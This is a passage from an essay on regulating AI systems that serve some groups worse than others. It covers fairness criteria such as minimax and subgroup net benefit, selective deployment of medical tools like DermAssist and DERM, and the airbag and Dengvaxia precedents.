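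That does not let a developer discount victims because they are anonymous. If B has 10,000 patients and an error rate 8 percentage points higher, some of them will certainly suffer, even if no one can name them beforehand.

Knowing who would be harmed may matter more once a system is in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if stopping meant the five patients died. Likewise, a hospital might be able to justify using an AI in general, but not ordering its doctors to accept a diagnosis they can see is wrong.

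### Which groups count

The main difficulty for the rule is deciding what counts as a group. Suppose that in group A the AI avoids 5,400 of the doctors' errors and makes 900 new ones. Group A does better overall, but the 900 patients affected by the new errors are also a set of people, and they all do worse. Almost every new technology makes some people worse off, so a rule that protected every possible set of people would block almost all of them.

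Broad categories create the opposite problem. In Koopman's example, the 10,000 people whom driverless cars kill each year are all children near schools. If human drivers had killed 12,000 pedestrians a year, few of them schoolchildren, pedestrians as a category would be safer. The cars could pass Recommendation 1 unless a regulator treated schoolchildren as a separate category.

A regulator could define the groups by traits that the law already protects, such as race and sex. This list is easy to apply, and engineers cannot tailor it to suit their product. But lawmakers wrote it to prevent discrimination, so it omits other groups that a faulty system can harm just as much, such as cyclists and people who have had tuberculosis. Checking one trait at a time can also miss a system that does well for women overall and for Black patients overall but badly for Black women.

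The rule could instead protect only groups that people can identify before release. This would exclude the 900 patients, whom nobody could pick out until the AI had made its errors. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the regulator would have to include any group that reasonable testing would reveal. As testing improved, the groups would get smaller, until the rule came close to giving every patient a veto. This is less of a problem in medicine, because a developer who can predict which patients the AI will fail can often leave them with human doctors. Self-driving cars don't allow this solution, because cyclists cannot choose to share the road only with human drivers.

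A regulator could instead protect only groups that are already badly off, as Recommendation 5 does for road users who suffer disproportionate harm. This rule would permit the AI that raised errors from 5% to 6% in a well-served group while cutting them from 25% to 10% in a neglected one. (The European panel would be stricter, since it allowed no increase in total harm to other road users.) But the rule would not protect group B in the original example, because doctors served both groups equally well and the AI created the disadvantage.

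The last candidate is groups that get nothing in return for the risk they bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology and dies when debris from a passing plane lands on him. Passengers accept a small risk in exchange for travel, but Jeb bears a risk without that benefit. Contractualists can answer that he benefits from a wider principle that lets everyone pursue their own way of life at slight risk to others. That answer may be enough when the risk is one in a million, but it would not satisfy a patient in group B, whose risk of misdiagnosis nearly doubles.

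Recommendation 1 also has a weakness, because the panel's wording does not let manufacturers count what people get in return for a risk. A blind person, for example, might gladly accept a slightly more dangerous car to travel alone. The ban on trade-offs makes sense when one person takes the risk and another benefits, but it is harder to defend when the risk and the benefit fall to the same person, who can choose.

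None of these lists is adequate alone. Groups that reasonable testing could identify are the best starting point, since they include people the law overlooks but not every unlucky individual. A regulator would still have reason to treat a loss as more serious if it is large, or if it falls on people who were already badly served or who get nothing from the system. The rule then requires judgement and is no longer a veto, so regulators will sometimes allow a small loss to a group that was doing well.

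### Paying the people who lose

Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. A patient in B gains nothing from a payment no one makes, so meeting this test does not answer the complaint. Actual payment might answer it. Robert Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without the harmful act.

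Endörfer asks what airlines would owe people like Jeb. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, each has a one-in-a-million risk of injury from falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate an injured person. The airlines could give everyone at risk $0.50 beforehand, or give $500,000 to each person who is injured. Both schemes cost $5 million on average.

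A person who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either scheme, and would choose the advance payment if it rose to $1. An ex ante contractualist therefore struggles to explain why an injured farmer should get more than his 50 cents. Endörfer finds this callous, which is a strong objection. Many people would be cautious enough to prefer the insurance, but Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment would change their minds. The ex post approach can explain why the injured farmer should get more. Compensation also makes that approach less restrictive, because an injured person who is fully compensated no longer has a complaint strong enough to justify grounding the planes.

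Paying the right people would be harder in medicine. The AI misdiagnoses 1,800 patients in group B. Doctors would have diagnosed at least 800 of them correctly, but often nobody could tell which ones. The hospital could pay all 1,800 patients $50,000 each, which would cost $90 million, or $1,000 for every patient in group A.

The European and German advisers differed over who should pay when a manufacturer has done nothing wrong. In Recommendation 20, Bonnefon and colleagues suggested schemes that could compensate crash victims without finding anyone at fault. The European panel added that insurance must not become an excuse for failing to prevent crashes. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compared automated cars to airbags. It held that if an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution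 is not liable. Without some other fund, a careful company's victims would bear the loss themselves.

Some losses are beyond compensation. A payment can support the family of someone who has died, but it cannot meet Nozick's standard for the person who died, and money cannot restore the years a patient loses when a doctor or an AI misses a cancer. Endörfer also notes Nozick's point that people may still fear an injury even when they know they would receive full compensation for it.

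For deadly risks, it would be better to compensate a group by reducing the other dangers it faces. If driverless taxis made cycling more dangerous, a city could tax the taxis to build separate cycle lanes, bringing cyclists' overall risk below its old level. The taxis would still fail Recommendation 1 if they remained more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers on the same roads. But cyclists would be safer overall than before, and a contractualist could justify the arrangement to each of them.

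## The case against unequal performance itself

In the changed version of the medical example, the AI lowers the rate of misdiagnosis from 10% to 5% in group A and from 20% to 12% in group B. The rule that no group may lose therefore permits its release. Some critics still object, because a patient in B is more than twice as likely to be misdiagnosed as a patient in A. They appeal to equal standing, earlier injustice or lasting effects, and each of these reasons applies to different cases.

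### Why a gap might matter when everyone gains

A hospital owes all its patients equal concern, and a gap in performance between groups can be evidence that someone failed to show it. Google's skin software was trained on very few examples of the darkest skin type. A developer who could have collected more but did not bother has treated some patients as less important, even if the software helps them a little. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that stigma and unequal concern are themselves harms, which performance measures leave out. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed all of them. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had made plain that it would rather have no pools than integrated pools.

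This complaint depends on why the gap exists. If a developer did everything reasonable and the gap remains only because one group's scans are harder to read, those patients have been unlucky, but nobody has slighted them. The complaint is also weak for groups that nobody looks down on, such as patients whose X-rays show tubes.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman instead appeals to history, arguing in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that people today have a duty not to compound earlier wrongs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* gives Hellman's example of a lender who refuses a woman a loan because her income is low, the result of employers underpaying her as a woman. The lender adds to the harm of that earlier injustice, even though it has not discriminated by sex.

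Hellman (2024) points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that past injustice affects data in two ways. It can make the data inaccurate, in which case more accurate data will help. But it can also leave people with less money, worse health or fewer skills, and then a system that measures those things correctly will still compound the injustice. A lender's software could therefore have identical error rates for women and men and still be objectionable on Hellman's view, while a performance gap unrelated to past injustice would not compound it. The duty not to compound injustice is also hard to use as a reason for withholding the medical AI, since withholding it would hurt group B too.

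The remaining worry is that a group that gets worse service will fall further behind. Patients who distrust a clinic may stay away, and the next version of the software will then have fewer of their records to learn from. These effects could cancel the initial gain. If a patient who stays away counts as misdiagnosed, group B would lose its whole benefit from the AI once about 9% of its patients stayed away, since 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20. But the prediction that patients will stay away could be wrong. Those in B may have trusted the doctors even less, since the doctors misdiagnosed them more often. A hospital could check by comparing each group's attendance before and after it introduces the AI.

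### The levelling-down objection

Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad even if nobody caused it and it has no further effects. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, called them *telic egalitarians* and described a case that isolates their view. Half the world's population lives on each side of an Atlantic that nobody has crossed, and neither half knows the other exists. In one version of this world, one half have lives worth 100 and the other half have lives worth 200. In the other version, everyone has a life worth 145. The unequal world has the higher average and its inequality has no effects, so anyone who prefers the equal world because of its equality must think inequality is bad in itself.

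Parfit then raised what he called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. A natural disaster that reduced the better-off to everyone else's level would be good in one way, and so would destroying the eyes of the sighted without helping the blind. The objection is that nothing about these changes would be good. Egalitarians can answer that the changes would be wrong overall, since they care about well-being too, but this still leaves them saying that the changes are good in one way. In the medical example, a telic egalitarian would have to see something good in raising group A's error rate to match B's.

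### Software that levels down

In practice, developers do narrow gaps between groups by making results worse for the group that had been doing better, often without noticing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell tried two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed the gap between men and women partly in this way.

Developers usually look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Reversing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only a little, so they can equalize the groups with the least loss of accuracy by reversing such predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. In a cancer-screening program that misses more Black patients, this means moving some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which helps them, but also moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which helps nobody.

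*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on models that detect features such as glasses or a smile in celebrity photographs. It compared results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. The table gives the share of true cases that some of the models found, averaged over 13 features.

| Training method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
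|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one model per feature | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| The same, with a penalty for the gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary training, one model for all features | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 points |
| The same, with some examples weighted more | 67.4% | 59.7% | 7.7 points |
| The same, with separate outputs for each group | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 points |

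A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the penalty, which made the model miss far more cases in both groups. Weighting helped one group but hurt the other. Separate outputs helped both but apparently caused more false alarms, because accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in each group. Levelling down is therefore common but avoidable. Zietlow and colleagues explain that large image models fit their training examples almost perfectly, so a penalty has hardly any gap to correct in those examples. The gap appears on new images, and the best remedy is more varied data from the worse-served group.

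A legal settlement has had a similar result. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discriminatory housing advertisements by agreeing to bring the mix of people who saw each advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran identical advertisements with and without Meta's correction. The correction improved the mix but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it set targets for the mix but not for the number of people reached. When the researchers instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, at lower cost.

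### What egalitarians can reply

Some egalitarians accept the implication that Parfit found troubling. He quotes Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin would not blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters". Parfit's moderate egalitarians add that when a change makes some people better off and nobody worse off, the benefit always outweighs the new inequality. They would prefer having half the people at 100 and half at 200 to having everyone at 100. But they could still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, so their concern for equality can affect which outcome they choose.

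Parfit (2012) answered that a moral theory must not only reach the right overall verdict but also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between Temkin's and Parfit's intuitions about the blind. In 1997, Parfit himself thought the objection forceful but not decisive.

*Deontic egalitarians* avoid it. They think inequality is unjust only when it involves wrongdoing, so they can say that group B is entitled to better service but not to have group A's service made worse. This view fits AI well, since developers choose their training data and decide when to stop improving a model. But it also means that nobody can complain of injustice when a gap was unavoidable.

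Another reply is that a gap is evidence of a problem rather than the problem itself. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, start from the fact that every real system fails to give some people what they should get. Comparing groups shows whether those failures fall mainly on one group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell also think that such comparisons are useful warnings, but that problems arise when developers treat a smaller gap as the goal.

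Developers who still want a target for the gap between groups can combine it with a limit for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that requiring both equality and a minimum level for each group makes levelling down impossible. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a penalty on the gap can reward harm to the better-off group unless harm in each group is also capped.

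Levelling down can occasionally be a useful tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's law on same-sex marriage was in dispute, and many gay and lesbian residents welcomed this as support. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell suggest that a developer could reduce a model's performance for the largest group of customers, so that nobody would buy it until it worked for everyone. Withholding a medical system would be safer than degrading it, because a hospital might use the degraded version.

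### The priority view and minimax fairness

Parfit's own alternative was the *priority view*, that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compared being badly off to being at high altitude, where people would struggle to breathe even if nobody lived below them. Likewise, how much it matters to help people depends on how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is better off. Levelling down has no appeal on this view, since it helps nobody.

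Suppose a developer can prevent either 900 errors in group A or 400 in group B in one year. Someone who wanted to minimize total errors would choose A, while someone who held the priority view would choose B if preventing an error there mattered more than 2.25 times as much (900 ÷ 400). The priority view does not specify how much more it matters. It also gives priority to people whose lives are going badly, who may not be the people the system serves badly. The European panel had a similar motive when it advised giving more protection to road users who suffer disproportionate harm.

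*Minimax fairness* is easier to apply because it needs no weights. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, define it as choosing the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. If ε*ₖ*(*h*) is the error rate of model *h* in group *k*, the chosen model is

*h*\* = argmin*ₕ* max*ₖ* ε*ₖ*(*h*)

Their program trains a model, gives more weight to groups with high error rates, and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of these models. No group does worse under the minimax solution than under any model with equal error rates. If the equal rate were 10%, every group's error rate under the minimax solution would be 10% or lower.

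In an invented case with the same two groups, a developer might have these options:

| Option | Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate | Errors per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total errors | 5% | 12% | 5,700 |
| Equal error rates | 10% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Minimax | 7% | 10% | 7,300 |
| Fewest errors with no group above 10.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 6,000 |

Minimax avoids the pointless 2,700 errors that equality would add in group A. But it still adds 1,800 errors in A to prevent 200 in B, or nine for every one prevented. Diana and colleagues therefore also let the developer cap every group's error rate and minimize total errors within that cap. In the table, a cap of 10.5% prevents 150 errors in B and adds 450 in A, which many people would find easier to defend. Zietlow and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in practice. When they created extra training images for whichever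 of four groups was doing worst, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Which kind of error developers minimize also matters. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that minimax fairness usually counts only inaccuracy as harm, though a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan. But if developers minimized only missed cases, a model could get a perfect score by flagging everyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up", in which developers set a minimum share of cases that the system must find in every group and accept some loss of accuracy to reach it. Hospitals would then have to pay for the extra follow-up.

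### Subgroup net benefit

Error rates do not show how much a system improves anyone's health. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, tried to measure that directly. The work was a collaboration between the universities of Manchester and Cambridge and the health-data company IQVIA. They give each group a score:

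subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ / *N*) × [*TP* − *FP* × *t* / (1 − *t*)]

Here π is the share of the group who have the disease or will develop it, so 1 − π is the group's score before anyone uses the model. *N* is the size of the group, *TP* is the number of people the model correctly flags and *FP* is the number of false alarms. The treatment's effectiveness, λ, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). The last term subtracts the harm of false alarms, using *t*, the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If that level is 15%, one correct flag is worth about 5.7 false alarms.

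The researchers tested this on records from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their diabetes model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could offer help with diet and exercise. They set λ at 0.58 and *t* at 15%. Scores are per 10,000 people:

| Ethnic group | No one treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
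| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian patients fell from 421 to 373. Yet the model's risk estimates were too extreme in all the minority groups, perhaps because 94% of the patients were white. A model can therefore perform worse for a group and still help it most, if the group has more disease to prevent. Treating a random 5% of people would have narrowed the same gap by 25 while harming both groups, which is an example of levelling down. Leaving ethnicity out of the model made it underestimate Asian patients' risk and reduced their score by 32.

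Using the lung cancer model to choose whom to scan raised the score of the most deprived fifth of patients by 5 per 10,000 and reduced the gap between them and the least deprived fifth from 42 to 38. When the researchers limited scans to 3% of people, directing more scans to the most deprived could raise that group's score by up to 4.2 while lowering the overall score by at most 0.8. A prioritarian would find that trade attractive. These figures are calculated from past records, though, and depend on the assumed values of λ and *t*.

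### From choosing a model to releasing it

Researchers designed most of these criteria to choose between models. A regulator deciding on release can also keep the doctors, which changes what the criteria recommend. In the example where both groups gain, the AI narrows the gap in percentage points, so withholding it for the sake of equality would preserve the wider gap. (A regulator who compared ratios would reach the opposite conclusion.)

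Minimax fairness favours release here, because the worst group's error rate would fall from 20% to 12%. In the original example it favours the doctors, as maximin does. Zietlow and colleagues advise deploying a model only if its error rate in the worst-served group is low enough. A regulator should set that limit with the existing service in mind, because a fixed limit of 10% would exclude an AI that errs on 12% of group B even though B's doctors err on 20%. A regulator using subgroup net benefit would likewise need to compare a model with what doctors already do, whereas the diabetes study compared its model with treating nobody.

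A developer can also narrow the gap in service without changing the software. If specialists rechecked the AI's results for group B and corrected a third of its errors without adding new ones, B's error rate would fall from 12% to 8%. This would take 10,000 extra reviews and prevent 400 errors, and group A would lose nothing unless the specialists had less time for its patients.

Delay is harder to justify. Suppose a year's work would reduce the AI's error rate in group B from 12% to 5%, and the developer would do the work only if the regulator withheld approval. Waiting would cause 5,300 extra errors that year, 800 of them in B, and then prevent 700 a year in B. In group B, the errors prevented would exceed the extra errors about 14 months after the delayed release, but in the whole population this would take more than seven and a half years. Someone who gave enough priority to B could still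 defend the wait.

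## The case for releasing a system only where it works well

Delaying a system until it works for every group leaves the people it already works for with worse service in the meantime, while releasing it to everyone may harm the group it serves badly. Selective deployment is meant to avoid both problems. Vandersluis and Savulescu's clearest example is Adjutorium, a tool that predicts the survival chances of women with breast cancer under different treatments. The van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge built and tested it on the records of nearly one million women. The lab left men out because only about one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, which leaves few male records to learn from, and because hormonal differences mean that findings for women may not apply to men. Yet men with the disease are 35% more likely to die of it than women, so they also need good predictions.

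Vandersluis and Savulescu think the lab was right. Many women could benefit at once, and men were no worse off than before. If the lab had included the few men it could find, the tool might have given them bad advice and become less accurate for women too. Withholding it from everyone would have been levelling down. This case is about as favourable to selective deployment as any could be, because the disease really is rare in men, a patient's sex is normally on record, and men can still consult the doctors they relied on before.

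### When leaving a group out reduces errors

In the original example with 100,000 patients, a hospital would make 5,500 errors if it used the AI for group A and doctors for group B, compared with 6,300 using the AI for everyone and 10,000 using doctors for everyone. The advantage doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *n*ₖ be the number of patients in group *k*, and let *a*ₖ and *d*ₖ be the error rates of the AI and the doctors there. If each group gets whichever service is better for it, then

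Σ *n*ₖ min(*a*ₖ, *d*ₖ) ≤ min(Σ *n*ₖ*a*ₖ, Σ *n*ₖ*d*ₖ)

so the total can never be higher than it would be with one service for everyone. No group is worse off than it was with doctors, either. People who want to minimize total harm and people who want to protect every group can therefore agree on selective deployment, at least when it costs little. An egalitarian may still object, because the doctors served both groups equally well and now B has twice A's error rate.

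In the changed example, where doctors misdiagnose 20% of group B and the AI misdiagnoses 12%, selective deployment would be a mistake. Keeping B with the doctors would raise total errors from 5,700 to 6,500, and all 800 extra errors would fall on B. A developer should leave a group out only if the AI does worse for that group than the service its members would otherwise get, not just because it does worse for them than for other people.

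The calculation also assumes that the hospital can sort patients perfectly. If it wrongly sends a share *m* of group B to the AI and a share *f* of group A to the doctors, total errors become

5,500 + 800*m* + 4,500*f*

If a hospital sent everyone in group B to doctors, and also sent 18% of group A to doctors as a precaution, it would make slightly more errors overall than if it used the AI for everyone. Group B would still be better off.

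### DermAssist and the conditions for exclusion

Google's skin software is a harder case. In 2021 Google used it in DermAssist, an app that suggests possible skin conditions from a user's photographs, and obtained European certification for the app. The software covered 26 conditions, but the darkest skin type accounted for only 46 training samples and one of the 4,146 validation samples, so the developers had no examples of many conditions on that skin type.

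These counts do not show that the app harms anyone. According to Vice's *Google’s New Dermatology App Wasn’t Designed for People With Darker Skin*, Google's slides put the app's accuracy at 87.9% for Black patients, the highest for any ethnic group. But the study behind those slides included no patients with the darkest skin type, so it does not show that the app is safe for them. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask what Google should do if the app helps light-skinned patients with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but not dark-skinned ones.

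Their answer depends on which errors the app makes. If it raises too many false alarms on dark skin, it may still help by sending more people to specialists in time. Google should then offer it to everyone and tell each group how accurate it is for them. If the app would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, for instance by telling them a cancer is harmless, there is a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned patients while Google urgently collects more data.

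Vandersluis and Savulescu are most willing to exclude a group when its members would be no worse off, they can get suitable care from people, and nobody could collect the missing data soon. They also want developers to tell excluded patients why they are excluded and when the exclusion should end.

DermAssist may not meet the condition about data. Images of melanoma on dark skin are scarce because the disease is about 30 times more common in light-skinned people in the US, but Google was worth about $1.5 trillion and could presumably have paid for more images. Vandersluis and Savulescu assume, for the sake of argument, that money would not solve the problem quickly. They also warn against applying their conclusion to common diseases such as diabetes, where a developer has plenty of chances to collect data from darker-skinned patients.

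### Four objections

Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish an app that serves only light-skinned people from an emergency room that turns Black patients away, though the two can look alike. They argue that the hospital could admit those patients immediately by changing its policy, whereas nobody yet knows how to build an app that is accurate for people with darker skin. They concede that the distinction is not clear-cut, since the data may be missing because researchers never tried hard enough to reach those patients.

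Vandersluis and Savulescu also challenge critics to be consistent. The men whom Adjutorium leaves out include men of African descent, who are more likely than white men to get breast cancer. Someone who thinks that nobody should benefit before a historically mistreated group does would have to deny the tool to women. This is a good reply to an absolute rule, but a critic could instead give extra weight to the interests of disadvantaged patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu do this too, following Parfit's priority view, and still conclude that a large enough benefit to light-skinned patients would justify releasing the system. They admit that nobody has shown that DermAssist provides such a benefit.

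A more practical worry is that a company that can sell to 90% of patients now may never spend the money to serve the other 10%. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it.

Britain has tried something similar. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Recommendations* of May 2025 allow hospitals to use a program called DERM to assess skin lesions in patients with suspected cancer, but require a health professional to also review the results for people with black or brown skin. The company that makes DERM has three years to collect evidence, including on those patients, and NICE may withdraw its guidance if the company does not. NICE reviewed the recommendations in March 2026 and left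 them unchanged.

NICE had no evidence that DERM was worse on dark skin. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the company's data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but there was little of it. Of two main studies, one had no Black patients and the other had 1%. People with darker skin are assessed by both DERM and a doctor, and one estimate suggested that adding a professional's review could raise the share of cancers found from 95% to about 98%. The review may also lead to more needless appointments, because reviewers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions that a patient could leave the urgent pathway.

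Exclusion may also become permanent. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this for very small groups, because the main danger to someone with a unique condition is that a system will treat them as an ordinary case. For groups that are merely expensive to include, they think developers should spend more per person than they did on the majority, with government help if necessary. They add that people who join later can benefit because earlier users have already uncovered faults.

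Those replies depend on human service staying good, and it may not. In the example, the doctors' workload would fall from 100,000 patients to 10,000. A hospital might cut posts, and doctors who see fewer cases might lose some of their skill. If their error rate in group B rose above 18%, B would be better off with the AI. Their error rate could also fall, since they would have more time for each patient. Vandersluis and Savulescu recommend better training for doctors and easier, subsidized appointments for excluded groups, but a hospital that bought the AI to save money may not want to pay for these measures.

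Doctors may also serve the excluded group poorly. DERM's maker told NICE that health professionals are less accurate on darker skin. The company had an interest in saying so, but NICE's committee agreed that skin cancer is harder to detect on darker skin. England also had only 659 consultant dermatologists in 2021, with 159 full-time consultant posts vacant. A regulator who permits selective deployment should therefore keep measuring how well doctors serve the excluded group, and end the exclusion if the AI becomes the better option.

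### How to keep a system away from the people it fails

The simplest way to restrict a system to certain patients is to ask about a trait. A clinic can easily restrict Adjutorium to women, but skin colour is harder. Google's slides grouped patients by ethnicity, although people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones. Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin colour with an instrument, not the usual six-point scale. The list of traits can also keep growing. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that trans women and very young women may be too rare in breast cancer data for a tool to predict well for them.

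A developer can instead restrict a system to certain places or conditions, as driverless-car companies do when they limit where their cars may drive. DERM is unsuitable for about a quarter of the lesions in the urgent pathway, including those under nails, behind hair, or on palms and soles. Staff can see where a lesion is without knowing anything else about the patient. But Black and Asian people more often have lesions on their palms and soles, so a rule based on body parts excludes them more often.

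When nobody knows in advance whom a system will fail, developers can use an *out-of-distribution detector*, a program that flags cases unlike the training examples so that a person can handle them. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that a detector may fail on the patients who most need it, for the same reasons as the model it is supposed to check. It can also miss patients whose images look ordinary but whom the model misjudges because it learned from faulty labels. Goetz and colleagues recommend always involving a person when the result directly affects a patient.

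*Deferral* rules pass a case to a person when the system is likely to be wrong. The simplest ones use only the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be far too low. A better rule also considers whether the doctor would do any better. For a case *x*, the system defers if

P(doctor is wrong | *x*) + *c* < P(AI is wrong | *x*)

where *c* is the cost of the doctor's time, measured in errors. If doctors are also bad at reading a group's scans, the rule will rightly leave some difficult cases with the AI. But it needs good estimates of both probabilities, and those are hard to obtain for a group with few examples.

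An early attempt to make deferral fair across groups required each patient's group as an input at the time of use. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, removed that requirement. They train a separate model for each group, and another program uses the image to set the weight given to each model and to the doctor. On several collections of medical images, this gave better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and doctors' time than methods that dealt with fairness or deferral separately. Developers still need group labels during training, so the method is not designed to protect unlabelled groups.

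None of these methods works if the group can't be identified when the system is used. They are also much less useful on the road, where the person at risk may be a bystander. A clinic can send a patient to a doctor, but a driverless car cannot send a child on a crossing to a human driver. The company can only restrict the car, for example by keeping it off streets near schools when children are arriving or leaving. That would help in Koopman's imagined case, where all the victims are near schools, but not if the cars endangered cyclists on every street. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that a developer should delay a medical system if there is no workable way to exclude its likely victims. Someone who wanted to minimize total harm would disagree whenever the benefit to everyone else outweighed the harm to those victims.

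### Airbags

American regulators faced a similar choice over airbags in the 1990s. Federal rules required airbags to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a seat belt, so they had to inflate with great force. That force could kill a child or a short driver who sat too close. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that by November 1997 airbags had saved about 2,600 people and killed 87, more than half of them children. That is about 30 lives saved for each death. But young children in the front seat, as a group, appeared more likely to die in a frontal crash with a passenger airbag than without one.

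The regulator kept airbags and tried to protect the people they endangered. It required more prominent warnings that children should sit in the back. In March 1997 it allowed manufacturers to install weaker airbags. From January 1998 owners could apply to have an on-off switch fitted if, for example, they had to put a baby in the front seat or could not sit at least 10 inches from the steering wheel.

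The switch was a form of selective deployment, and it relied on the driver. A parent could forget to turn the airbag off for a child, or to turn it back on for an adult. Weaker inflation did not require anyone to recognize who was at risk. In 2000 the regulator ordered further changes, which manufacturers phased in from 2003 to 2006. Many newer cars use sensors to turn the passenger airbag off when a small child is in the seat. Deaths from airbags became rare, though parents had also moved many children to the back seat.

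### Dengvaxia

A person's second dengue infection is usually more dangerous than the first. The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia seems to act like a silent first infection, so it protects people who have already had dengue but can make a later infection more severe in people who have not. Its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, did not establish this before releasing the vaccine. According to the World Health Organization's position paper, reproduced by the NITAG Resource Center (2020), researchers took blood before vaccination from only 13% of trial participants.

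In 2016 the WHO's advisers recommended the vaccine for places where about 70% or more of the target age group had already had dengue. Because this rule selected places, it could not protect the children there who had never been infected. The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren that April. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* that more than 830,000 received at least one dose, and they assume that 15% of these, or about 125,000, had never had dengue.

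In November 2017 Sanofi Pasteur announced results from a new test that could estimate who had been infected with dengue before the vaccine trials. Among never-infected children aged 9 to 16, 0.40% of those who received the vaccine developed severe dengue within five years, compared with 0.17% of those who did not. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance, but the increase was statistically significant when the researchers included younger children. In previously infected children aged 9 to 16, the vaccine reduced severe dengue by 84%. Flasche and colleagues estimated that in the Philippines the vaccine would prevent about 18 hospital admissions for each one it caused.

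*Deliberations of the SAGE working group*, by Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues, describes how the WHO's advisers then compared two policies. Countries could vaccinate everyone in places where more than 80% of people had already had dengue, or test each person and vaccinate only the previously infected. Vaccinating a million children in a place where 80% had already been infected would prevent about 3,200 severe cases and cause 460 over five years. Some of those 460 children might have become severely ill later anyway, after a natural second infection, but the advisers thought that causing a potentially fatal disease earlier was still an ethical problem.

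In April 2018 the World Health Organization's vaccine advisers recommended testing children before giving them Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine. Wilder-Smith and colleagues compare it with rotavirus vaccines, which very rarely cause a bowel obstruction. Nobody can predict which babies will have that reaction, but a blood test can identify most of the children whom Dengvaxia endangers. The duty to do no harm might therefore require doctors to find those children and not vaccinate them.

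Testing works only if the test is accurate and people are willing to take it. If 80% of children have had dengue and the test wrongly clears 20% of those who have not, a vaccination programme would put 4% of all children at risk. With a 2% error rate, it would endanger 0.4%. If the more accurate test also recognized 95% of the previously infected, vaccinating the children it cleared would prevent about 3,040 severe cases per million children and cause about 9. Vaccinating everyone would prevent a net 2,740, so testing first is better unless the need for a blood test puts off more than about a tenth of families.

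The real programmes did far worse than that. In 2018 no rapid test had been validated for the purpose. The Philippines had stopped its programme in December 2017, and Flasche and colleagues say this broke public trust in the vaccine. The legal dispute lasted until October 2026, when a court acquitted a former health secretary and other officials of graft over the purchase (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). In *Information on Dengvaxia® (Dengue Tetravalent Vaccine)*, Sanofi attributes "extremely low" uptake to the testing requirement. The company announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the vaccine because of low demand, according to CDC's *Dengue Vaccines*.

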